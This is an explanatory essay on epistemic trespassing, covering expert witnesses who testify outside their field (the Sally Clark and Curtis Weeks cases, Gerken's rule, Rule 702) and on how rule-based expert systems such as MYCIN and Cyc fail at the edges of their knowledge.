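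Ballantyne expects that experts who answer questions outside their field will most often defend doing so by saying that their skills transfer. Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist who writes about religion, has suggested that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Even if experts' skills do transfer, they still have to learn the other field's evidence.

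In an experiment on transfer, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target that was not where it appeared to be, because water bends light. Only one of two groups was taught about refraction. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who understood refraction needed fewer shots to hit it. However, the two tasks were very similar and close together in time.

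Transfer is less reliable the more the new situation differs from the old one. Ballantyne describes a study of Brazilian children who could do arithmetic while selling food in the street but couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In another study, people solved a puzzle about medicine and then failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure.

People can also apply a skill to a problem it doesn't fit. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of them gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in problems like this. An expert who applies a familiar method to another field's question can make the same mistake, and the method will feel just as natural as it does in the expert's own field.

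Ballantyne concludes that trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their field, should usually doubt that their skills have transferred. They have no record of good judgement in the new field, and even small changes of setting can prevent transfer. They may also lack the background knowledge that general skills depend on. For example, the advice to consider both sides doesn't help someone who doesn't know the other side's best argument.

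This evidence justifies caution more clearly than it justifies presuming that experts will fail outside their field. Many of the participants were children or people solving puzzles, and an experienced scientist may transfer skills better than they did. Ballantyne also describes a study by Samuel Wineburg in which historians and high school students interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but the historians as a group, some of whom had no training in American history, did better than the students. The historians' habit of asking who wrote a document and why was useful outside their own speciality. Skill seems to decline with distance from an expert's field, so experts should probably lower their confidence more the further a question is from their own field.

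Another limitation is that the principle helps only people who recognize that they are trespassing. Ballantyne expects many trespassers not to notice, citing the Dunning-Kruger effect. The explanation for that effect is disputed, but even without it, an expert who thinks vitamin C is simply a chemistry question will see no reason to apply the principle.

Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, so he suggests they not do it alone. If a chemist shows an idea to a cancer specialist who says it sounds right, the chemist has more reason to believe it. But the chemist must still choose the specialist, and may not know enough to tell whether that person's views are typical of the field.

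### What outsiders can contribute

Some philosophers think Ballantyne is too suspicious of experts who make judgments outside their field, because many fields overlap. A tax lawyer who points out a mistake in a company's accounts is doing an accountant's job, but may be fully competent to do it. A nurse who notices that a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee should say so, even though the nurse could not perform the operation.

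Neither case contradicts the principle. A field can be as narrow as the questions that tax law and accounting share, and on those the lawyer has enough evidence and skill. The nurse doesn't need surgical expertise to know which knee is injured. But the objection shows that job titles are a poor way to identify people who are answering outside their field. It also suggests that where two professions routinely work together, a colleague's objection deserves a hearing before the colleague has proved that they are qualified to make it.

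A more fundamental problem is that someone has to decide who is trespassing, as Noah Smith points out in his Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* Ballantyne lists Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, but Dawkins had focused mainly on religion for at least a decade, and it isn't obvious that philosophers have a better claim to the subject than clergy or sociologists.

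Communities of experts usually decide for themselves who belongs. Smith thinks this often works well but also allows "epistemic squatting", in which people who lack real expertise certify one another as experts and keep critics out. His examples are string theory, which he says physicists kept promising to make testable, and a school of macroeconomics whose members he blames for bad advice during and after the 2008 financial crisis. Both examples are contentious, but if a field really were like this, an outsider could use Ballantyne's defence that the field has nothing relevant to offer.

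Defining a domain of competence by a person's record of answers, rather than by their profession, works only where people can check the answers. Smith points out that chemists can prove their expertise by making things happen that cranks can't. In religion or literature there may be no agreed way to check answers, and then no record can settle who is qualified to give them.

Smith also criticizes Ballantyne for discussing the drawbacks of trespassing but not its benefits. Outsiders can suggest solutions that insiders wouldn't think of. He cites research in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters looked for ways to make safety gear comfortable enough that people would wear it. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. Outsiders may also force insiders to improve. Smith thinks Nate Silver, previously a baseball statistician, did this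 in election forecasting.

These benefits mostly come from proposing answers, which does not require much confidence in them. If a roofer suggests a new kind of knee pad for skaters, the skaters can try it on. Novel ideas can also be bad. Smith's historical examples, such as the mathematician John von Neumann in economics, are people whose ideas succeeded, so they can't show how often outsiders are right. Ballantyne's list can't show this either, because it contains only failures.

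Smith's best example is the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who publicly challenged official guidance on masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He says that she was right and that the epidemiologists later admitted it. Speaking with some confidence was useful in itself, since a tentative suggestion might have had no effect. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (2020) similarly argues that conduct that would be irresponsible towards vaccination may be obligatory towards a new virus. Many epidemiological questions about a new virus are still open, so experts in other fields have more to add. The evidence on established vaccines is extensive, and an outsider is unlikely to have noticed something the specialists missed. In the formula, *q* is much higher for established vaccines.

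### Telling listeners where the expertise stops

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts who testify outside their field should make clear that they aren't giving expert testimony if listeners are likely to think they are, or could reasonably think so. Satta (2022) quotes and examines this rule in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*. In one of Gerken's examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming and asks how it affects marine life. She specializes in the composition of the atmosphere, so under the rule she may answer, but should first say that the question is outside her expertise.

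Gerken's rule and Ballantyne's principle address different failures. A chemist who says "I'm no doctor, but I'm certain that vitamin C cures colds" follows Gerken's rule but ignores Ballantyne's principle. A chemist who has private doubts but gives a medical opinion in a newspaper without a caveat may satisfy Ballantyne's principle but break Gerken's rule. An honest expert needs to follow both, because listeners can't see how confident the expert is or where the expertise ends.

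Satta notes that the rule could mean either that flagging the answer makes it acceptable or that flagging only makes a wrong less serious, as when a driver who flees an accident at least calls an ambulance. The right reading probably depends on the setting. The meteorologist's viewers can look for another source, and little happens if they don't. Testimony outside one's field can do even less harm among scientists working together. Gerken's *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) argues that it can seriously hamper a collaboration but may also benefit it. A jury, however, has to reach a verdict on the evidence it hears and can't ask someone else.

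### Roy Meadow's evidence against Sally Clark

In November 1999 a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her baby sons Christopher and Harry. Christopher had died in December 1996 at 11 weeks old and Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks. According to O'Sullivan's *The numbers game*, the defence claimed that both were cot deaths, also known as sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician who testified for the prosecution, put the probability of two such deaths in one family at about 1 in 73 million, as the statistician Philip Dawid records in a statement on the trial.

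The calculation began with an estimate that the risk of one SIDS death was 1 in 8,543 for a family like the Clarks, who had several characteristics associated with low risk. Squaring this gives

(1/8,543) × (1/8,543) = 1/72,982,849,

or about 1 in 73 million. However, the general rule for two deaths is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first),

where the last term is the probability of a second death in a family that has already had one. Squaring is correct only if the first death makes no difference to the risk of a second. Brothers share many of their genes and usually a home, so a family that has lost one baby to SIDS may well be at higher risk of losing another. If the risk were ten times higher, for example, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million.

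Even a correct figure would have been easy to misunderstand. "1 in 73 million" is meant to be the chance, calculated before any baby has died, that a family like Clark's would have two SIDS deaths. A juror may take it as the chance that she was innocent. The jury knew that two babies had died and had to decide why. It is also very rare for a mother to murder two of her babies, so the jury needed to know how the probabilities of the two explanations compared.

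Suppose one such family in 73 million has two SIDS deaths and, using an invented number for illustration, one in 730 million has two babies murdered by their mother. If these were the only possible explanations, two SIDS deaths would be ten times as likely as two murders, and the chance of innocence before any other evidence would be about 91%. The medical evidence could then raise or lower this figure substantially. The illustration doesn't show that Clark was innocent, and Dawid (2004), in *Statistics and law*, warns that influential views on both sides of the case relied on dubious statistical arguments.

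In January 2002 the Royal Statistical Society wrote to the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, about the use of statistics in trials. Its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* cites the case as an example of a medical expert witness making a serious statistical error. The society also found "no statistical basis" for the figure, according to Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*.

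The probability of two natural infant deaths in one family is a question that belongs to two fields, because answering it requires knowing about infant deaths and about when probabilities can be multiplied. A doctor can square a number like anyone else, and might reasonably think that is the skill required, but is less likely to have the habit of checking for independence first. Whether cot deaths run in families is a medical question, so Meadow's mistake was not purely statistical. The calculation looked like simple arithmetic, and he may have gone wrong partly by not applying what paediatricians could tell him.

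It is unclear how much the figure influenced the jury. Times Higher Education reports a widespread view that the conviction rested on it, but Understanding Uncertainty, a website about probability and risk, says it is impossible to know.

### The appeals and the disciplinary case

Judges dismissed Clark's first appeal in October 2000. The Royal Statistical Society complained that the judges had relied on written submissions about the statistics and had not heard the expert statistical evidence. Clark's second appeal succeeded in January 2003, on two main grounds described in the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003). The principal ground was that the trial lawyers on both sides had not known about microbiological tests on samples from Harry's body. The results suggested that he might have died of natural causes, which also cast doubt on the finding that Clark had murdered Christopher. The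 other ground was that the statistics had misled the jury about how rare two natural deaths in one family are.

The court based its decision on the main ground of appeal, the undisclosed medical tests, and did not fully consider the statistics. According to a digest by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, the judges thought that the figure should never have gone before the jury as it did, and that it would probably have been enough by itself for the appeal to succeed. The case is still a weaker example of the dangers of trespassing than people often suppose, because keeping Meadow to paediatrics would not have revealed the tests. The judgment also questions the conduct of a pathologist working within his own field.

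The judges also rejected several coincidences that the prosecution had presented as signs of murder. One was that Clark had been alone with each baby when he was found lifeless. But mothers often spend much of the day alone with a young baby, so this would be common among natural deaths too. The prosecution made this mistake about probability without using any numbers, and no rule about who may testify on statistics would have prevented it.

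Clark's father complained about Meadow to the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. In July 2005 a disciplinary panel found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct and ordered his removal from the medical register, according to Mondaq's *I'm an expert get me out of here*. He appealed to the High Court and won in February 2006. The judge held that, with some exceptions, expert witnesses should be immune from professional discipline over their evidence. The council then appealed to the Court of Appeal, which ruled that October, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006).

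Family Law, a legal journal, reports that all three appeal judges rejected this immunity. A professional body can therefore discipline an expert for what they said in court. But two of the three agreed with the High Court that Meadow was not guilty of serious professional misconduct. One issue, according to Medical Law Reports' *General Medical Council v Meadow with HM Attorney General* (2007), was whether his failure to point out his lack of expertise amounted to such misconduct. Gerken's rule is meant to prevent this omission. Disclosing his lack of expertise might have led the lawyers to question the calculation sooner, but jurors may well remember "1 in 73 million" long after they have forgotten that the witness said he was not a statistician.

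### Rule 702 and the limits of a witness's field

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's opinion, a role the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) calls "gatekeeper". A witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must also help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

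Since an amendment took effect in December 2023, the party calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. Judges were already supposed to apply this standard, but some had admitted doubtful testimony and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. The amended rule also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the methods to the facts. The rule-makers explained that experts should not claim more than their methods can support, and warned forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their methods are subjective and could be wrong. The amendment therefore limits how confident experts may sound as well as what subjects they may discuss.

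Under Rule 702, which did not apply to Clark's trial in England, the prosecution would have had to show that Meadow's method of squaring the risk was reliable for two babies in the same family. This would probably have been difficult even if the judge had considered a paediatrician qualified to discuss the subject.

American courts require an expert to be qualified on the specific subject of the testimony, and a professional title is not enough. FindLaw's *Does Daubert Apply to None-Scientific Experts?* quotes a court as saying that a doctor is not presumed to know about every disease, just as a lawyer is not qualified to give an expert opinion on every subject of the law. In a case described in the Expert Institute's *Gastroenterology Expert’s Testimony Partially Excluded for Conclusions on Psychiatry Issues*, the court let a gastroenterologist testify about the treatment of Crohn's disease,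 a bowel disorder, but excluded some conclusions on psychiatry. However, a guide by the law firm Fish & Richardson notes that research in a neighbouring field may be enough, and that a witness on a medical matter may not need a medical degree. This is close to the view that overlapping fields give people real competence beyond their job titles.

### Trespassing witnesses

Satta argues that Gerken's rule is too permissive in court. Expert witnesses should not make claims outside their expertise, even with a disclaimer, if such claims normally require an expert. If a witness says "I'm not an expert on this, but...", the opposing lawyer should object, because the rules of evidence don't allow the witness to continue. Jurors may also forget the disclaimer after hours of testimony. And if the judge lets the witness go on, jurors who know the rules may reasonably conclude that the witness is qualified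 after all.

Satta's main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face while trying to escape in 1988. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, which in Texas required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but the jury convicted him, and three higher courts let the conviction stand.

Four witnesses testified as experts on HIV. For the prosecution, an infectious disease physician said the possibility of transmission by spitting was "low but certainly not zero". A psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon claimed that people had already caught HIV from saliva. The surgeon admitted that she had no formal training in infectious diseases. For the defence, a professor who ran a research programme on HIV infection testified that HIV in saliva was inactive and that nobody had shown that saliva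 could transmit the virus.

Satta thinks the judge should have excluded the psychologist and the surgeon, and could easily have identified both as trespassers. One needs no medical knowledge to see that orthopaedic surgery differs from the study of infectious diseases. He recommends checking a witness's credentials and track record, including professional standing, published research and whether other experts rely on that research. He uses a ranking by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. By this standard the professor was clearly the most qualified witness.

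If a juror recognizes that a witness is trespassing outside their field, Satta thinks this should count against the witness's reliability and honesty, and also against the side that called them. A lawyer would normally prefer a real expert, so choosing a trespasser suggests that no real expert would support the claim. This inference is weaker than those about the witness, since the party may have been unable to find or afford a better one. Satta himself warns that if judges set the standard for experts too high, some people will be unable to get the help they need.

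The Weeks trial supports excluding experts who testify outside their field more than it supports trusting jurors. The jury heard the information it needed to rank the witnesses, and the surgeon's admission worked much like the warning Gerken recommends, but the jury still convicted. Excluding the two who testified outside their field might not have changed the verdict, though, because the physician's testimony also left open the possibility of transmission.

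*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that when laypeople try to settle which of several disagreeing experts to trust, they do something very similar to trespassing. For example, they may discount one expert because of a financial interest without the expertise to judge whether another's interests are any less compromising. Satta's partial answer is to ask jurors only whether a witness is an expert on the subject, which is easier than deciding which expert is right. This works well for a psychologist testifying about a virus, but much less well for Meadow, whose credentials were in child health and who testified about the deaths of children. To notice where his expertise stopped, a juror would have had to know that multiplying the two risks required a separate justification.

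## How did rule-based expert systems fail at the edge of their knowledge?

Lawyers can ask an expert witness where their expertise stops, but a rule-based expert system can indicate its limits only if its builders wrote them in, which builders in the 1970s and 1980s seldom did. These programs are still easier to examine than a witness, because anyone who reads the rules can find out which one produced a bad recommendation, and often which one was missing.

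### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s, turning the knowledge of infectious disease specialists into several hundred if-then rules. One often-quoted rule applies when a patient has bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut. Together, these findings count as evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium.

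MYCIN worked through its rules by backward chaining, starting from possible conclusions and looking for facts to support them. It had a fixed list of organisms. To test for *Bacteroides*, it found every rule that could conclude "*Bacteroides*" and checked each rule's conditions. If it had no value for a condition, such as where the bacteria entered the body, it looked for other rules that could supply one. If there were none, it asked the doctor.

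*The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) explains that the simplest expert systems need reliable, unchanging data and a set of possible solutions small enough to search completely. Even a complete search covers only the solutions in that set. If a patient's real problem isn't among them, a diagnostic program can check every one and still report whichever the rules support best.

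The strength attached to a rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN scaled a rule down when its conditions were themselves uncertain, so a rule of 0.7 with conditions held at 0.8 contributed 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, their combined strength was

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

Two supporting rules of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give

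0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules doesn't matter. Weak evidence adds up quickly, so five rules of 0.4 each combine to 0.92. This is sensible if each rule draws on separate evidence, but if two rules respond to the same fact, the formula counts it twice. That is similar to the mistake Roy Meadow made when he multiplied the risks of two deaths in one family as if they were independent.

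A missing rule doesn't lower the total, so users can't tell from a total of 0.8 whether a case is within the system's domain. A patient with a condition the builders never considered can get the same 0.8 as a textbook case.

MYCIN left it to the doctor to decide whether a case belonged to its domain. The 1978 *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the instructions that users could read at the start, which include the sentence "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." The program then asked its questions on that assumption.

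### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN was very good within its domain. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They collected ten recommendations for each of ten patients with meningitis: one from MYCIN, five from infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, one each from a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from outside Stanford judged the recommendations without knowing where each came from.

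The judges found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65% of the time. The faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Eight judges rated each source on ten cases, and MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, compared with 50 for the best specialist. It is therefore fairer to say that MYCIN did as well as the specialists than that it did better. No score came close to 100%, probably because specialists disagree about good treatment.

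Every patient in the evaluation had meningitis, so the results are good evidence about MYCIN's accuracy inside its domain but not outside it. McCarthy notes that hospitals never put the program into routine use. Its best-known failures come from a computer scientist's experiments with it, and no one treated a patient based on those answers.

### Cholera, Legionnaires' disease and amniotic fluid

McCarthy's cholera example very probably came from a real run of MYCIN. His April 1983 notes for a paper, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), include the login details of a guest account for the program. They also record a bug in the March version, which accepted amniotic fluid as a suspected site of infection in a patient already identified as male. A July draft of his lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), discusses how cholera patients lose fluid but doesn't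 yet mention MYCIN's recommendation. The final version does, and it tells readers what to enter to get two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy prints no transcript, but he had access to the program and a habit of looking for absurd results.

MYCIN's rules dealt with which drug would kill the bacteria, and tetracycline is a reasonable answer to that question. But cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, sometimes within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid.

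McCarthy attributes the failure to the program's ontology, the kinds of things its rules could refer to. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. To write a rule about patients who die before their treatment ends, someone would first have had to give the program a way to represent dying.

Another part of the lecture, McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), describes two related gaps. First, MYCIN made no prognosis. Its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, and only the doctors who supplied the rules had thought about what the treatment would do. A user couldn't ask what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient might go home. Second, every system McCarthy knew of represented an event by the new situation it led to, which is awkward when two things happen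 at once. In cholera, the antibiotic is killing the bacteria while the damaged intestine is losing fluid, and the outcome depends on which process finishes first. McCarthy considered this a major unsolved problem for the field.

MYCIN did reject some inputs. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease and the *Legionella* bacteria that cause it only after the program was finished, and a doctor who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". McCarthy calls MYCIN "very stubborn" about this, but the reply was right for a program with no rules about *Legionella*. This crude form of abstention worked because the program compared each typed word with its vocabulary. It accepted cholera bacteria and intestines because both were in the vocabulary. It also accepted "male" and "amniotic fluid" for the same patient, because each was a valid answer to a different question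 and no rule compared them.

The refusal also depended on the doctor knowing what to type. A doctor who has never heard of *Legionella* will enter symptoms and laboratory results in words the program recognizes, and the program will check them as evidence for the organisms on its list. This doctor will never see "Unrecognized response", despite needing the warning more than a colleague who already suspects the right bacterium.

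### The car with measles

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) present another well-known example as a hypothetical. They write that a program for diagnosing skin diseases "might decide" that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body has measles, but they don't name a program or report testing one.

In later versions, the car became a 1969 Chevrolet, and the program asked whether the body had spots, what colour they were, and whether there were more on the trunk than elsewhere. Lenat's 2019 slides, *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, also gave the program a certainty of 92.71%. The story is therefore best treated as an illustration, and the 92.71% as part of the joke.

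It is still a fair illustration. Every question can be answered truthfully about a car, because cars have bodies and trunks. The program never asks whether the patient is alive, presumably because its builders had only living patients in mind. MYCIN's acceptance of amniotic fluid in a man shows the same weakness, and McCarthy recorded it as a bug in a particular version of a real program.

McCarthy calls expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually don't recognize their own limitations. Brittle programs tend to fail badly and without warning just outside the cases their builders foresaw. Lenat and Feigenbaum compare an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff. In their account, human competence also has an edge, but the plateau is much broader and the slope beyond it is gentler.

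### Why rules do not state their own limits

MYCIN is what Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, call a "middle-road" system. Builders of these systems focus on one task and write down the specialized knowledge it requires, often without specifying where that knowledge stops applying. MYCIN's rules connected symptoms with diseases and diseases with treatments, but the program had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

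A specialist who dictates the rule about *Bacteroides* has a certain kind of patient in mind. They don't specify that the patient must be human, or that nothing else will kill the patient first, because no colleague would need to be told. The rule enters the program without these conditions, so the program applies it whenever the stated conditions hold. Fitted statistical models can be just as confident far from their data, but because of how they generalize from examples.

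The way builders work makes the problem worse. Bobrow and colleagues advise them to choose routine tasks, collect test cases, and watch experts solve them. This advice helps make a program useful, but it also means the rules come from ordinary cases. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimate that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence at many practical tasks, and that the same number again would cover much of what full experts know. Each further rule covers a rarer case, so builders have less reason to add it.

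Bobrow and colleagues say that human experts use specialized knowledge for common cases and reason from fundamentals mainly in difficult ones. MYCIN had only the specialized knowledge, so it had to apply the same rules to difficult cases as to common ones.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning, which McCarthy lists among its major innovations because it lets a doctor decide whether to accept the advice. But the explanation covers only the rules the program used. In the cholera case, it would give a sound argument for tetracycline without mentioning fluid replacement, because MYCIN had no rule about it. Only a doctor who already knew to replace fluid would notice the omission.

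*Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, gives "flexibility" as the one-word reason for the program's success, meaning mainly that designers could easily revise its rules and that users weren't confined to a narrow, rigid form of interaction. This is compatible with McCarthy's charge of brittleness, because a program can be easy to repair once someone has found a gap but still run without alerting users to the gap.

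### Referrals and entry checks

A doctor who reaches the limit of their knowledge refers the patient to another specialist, and Bobrow and colleagues point out that medicine has a protocol for doing so. McCarthy imagines an advanced MYCIN that could reason that Dr. Smith knows about cholera because he specializes in tropical medicine. To do this, the program would need facts about what other people know and about what its own rules cover.

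A program with rules about its own limits could handle the cholera case well, since the name of the bacterium is enough to prompt a referral. It would help less if the doctor hadn't identified the disease. Whoever writes the rules about limits will also usually have the same patients in mind as when writing the medical rules, so the two sets of rules are likely to have gaps in the same places.

Entry checks are a simpler safeguard, in which builders list combinations that the program must reject, such as a male patient with an infection of the amniotic fluid. McCarthy thought someone who understood the program could fix this bug without much difficulty by modifying some rules and adding one. In a companion to the measles story, a program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old who claims to have held the same job for twenty years. A rule comparing age with years of employment would catch that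 error. But 100 facts can form 4,950 pairs, and someone has to think of each pair that makes no sense.

A safer approach is for builders to list the cases the program may accept and have it reject all others. If MYCIN had given advice only on blood infections and meningitis, it would have rejected the cholera case without a rule about cholera. But it would also have rejected some patients with other infections whom its rules could have helped. The check can also use only the facts the program collects, so it would not exclude the Chevrolet unless one of the questions was whether the patient is human.

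### Models of causes

Some builders tried to give programs the knowledge of fundamentals that MYCIN lacked. Bobrow and colleagues describe Sophie, which could reason from first principles to work out how a device should behave given its inputs. If the actual output was different, Sophie used the same knowledge to suggest which part might be broken.

A medical program with a causal model could predict how a patient's condition would change over time. If it calculated that fluid loss would kill an untreated cholera patient on the second day, it would find that a 14-day course of tetracycline would end too late. A causal model can also give some warning of its limits. When the patient's condition differs from the prediction and no disease in the model explains the difference, the case may well be outside the model's domain.

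In 1986, however, Bobrow and colleagues judged such systems too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them. A medical version would also have had to represent concurrent events, a problem McCarthy considered unsolved. A model that includes fluid loss but omits, for example, a patient's allergy will give confident but wrong answers about that patient.

Clancey (1986) describes a more modest step. MYCIN's exhaustive search was sufficient for the few diseases in its rules. NEOMYCIN, a later program, also included competing alternatives, such as diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis. Symptoms that fit one of these diseases better no longer had to count towards meningitis just because the program had no other explanation. This widened the domain to include the most likely mistakes, but the program's knowledge was still limited.

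### The breadth hypothesis and Cyc

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that general knowledge keeps people from failing abruptly at the edge of their expertise. For example, an engineer with a faulty circuit of an unfamiliar kind can draw on knowledge that is progressively weaker but more widely applicable: general electronics, then experience with the manufacturer's other products, then what everyone knows about electrical devices, such as that turning them off and on again may help.

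Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis is that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They said they would have called it a principle if they had had as much hard evidence for it as for the importance of specialized knowledge.

The main attempt to test the hypothesis was Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described a plan to spend a decade building a large base of facts and rules of thumb about the world, including common sense that an encyclopedia takes for granted, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. With enough of this knowledge, a skin disease program could work out that cars are not alive and that only living things get measles.

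Building CYC took far longer than planned. Lenat and Guha's *CYC* (1990), a midterm report, argued that the project might conclude in another five years. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) estimated that the project had so far taken 100 person-years and produced about a million handwritten axioms, or statements of common sense. By 2019, Lenat's slides gave totals of 2,000 person-years of work, $200 million in costs and 24.5 million axioms.

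A system can have a large number of axioms and still lack the most basic ones. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, tested Cyc in 1994 and found that it lacked the fact that people die without food, according to Stanford Magazine. After ten years of work on common sense, Cyc still had a gap very like the one that made MYCIN's cholera advice dangerous. Cyc grew a great deal afterwards, so the test is better evidence of how hard such gaps are to find in advance than of what the later system lacked.

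Cyc eventually found customers, as the title of MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) suggests. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to select groups of patients for clinical trials. According to Lenat's slides, his team had to add about 120,000 pieces of knowledge for this, and Cyc already had 99.5% of what it needed. That percentage seems to count the entire knowledge base as needed, since 120,000 is about 0.5% of 24.5 million. A trace of a typical question is more informative. About 95% of the statements Cyc used to answer it predated the project. If so, general knowledge carried over to a new task, as the breadth hypothesis predicts. But these are the company's own numbers, and they measure how much knowledge Cyc reused, not how it behaved on questions it couldn't answer.

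Being able to fall back on general knowledge is different from recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. Lenat and colleagues mention a child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. The child applies general knowledge about small things growing to something that doesn't grow. Atir and Dunning's short lesson on GPS similarly misled adults about invented GPS terms, and a broad knowledge base could cause similar errors in a machine. It would prevent absurd answers, such as diagnosing a car with measles, but it might replace some of them with plausible wrong answers, which are harder for a user to catch.

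### The user who knows the limits

McCarthy did not think every expert system needed common sense. He said MYCIN did reasonably well without it if the user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. Any physician would presumably know that a cholera patient's diarrhoea needs treatment, and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. In answers to questions in the July 1983 draft, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. He also suspected that programmers underestimate doctors because they always come to think of their users as idiots.

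This is a good reply to the cholera example, and it applies to most tools. A thermometer doesn't come with a warning against using it to measure blood pressure. But the reply puts a heavy burden on the doctor, who has to read the documentation and remember months later which cases the rules cover. The doctor also has to recognize that the patient is an exception, even though the program's questions, tone and certainty factors are the same as for any other patient. Then the doctor has to overrule the advice, and people tend to rely too much on advice that sounds confident.

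The famous examples of brittleness are poor tests of whether users can notice when a case is outside a program's knowledge, because a diagnosis of measles in a car is obviously wrong. McCarthy compares MYCIN with a program for the board game Go that looked all right as long as its opponent played reasonably but could be led into absurdity. Absurd inputs are easier to guard against than an infection that looks like one in the rules but needs different treatment. To notice the difference, a doctor needs much of the knowledge they were consulting MYCIN to get. A specialist in infectious diseases could therefore supervise the program well, but a general practitioner, who would gain more from its advice, would be less likely to catch its mistakes.

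Narrow systems have worked well where an organization took on part of this burden. R1, later called XCON, checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers and worked out how the parts fitted together. Its first prototype had about 750 rules and made mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues report that a group at the company monitored the problems, sorted them by cause, and assigned each kind to a specific person to fix. After more than 50 person-years of work, the system had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of the orders for one family of computers.

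R1 also had an advantage that no medical program has, because the company decided which parts customers could order. The prototype's database already described about 4,000 of them. When the company brought out a new type of computer, its staff knew in advance that the rules would need extending, whereas the developers of a medical program get no notice of a new disease before the first patient arrives.

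## Why do statistical models give confident answers far from their data?

Statistical models learn from past cases, so they don't depend on an expert remembering to state every rule. They often predict better than experts on new cases that resemble the old ones. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A prediction is clinical if a professional weighs the facts of a case in their head, and statistical if a formula or table combines the facts in a fixed way.

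### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail.

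Grove and Meehl also summarize 136 studies of medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and other outcomes. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so we can't use them to identify a type of question that clinicians should answer instead of a formula.

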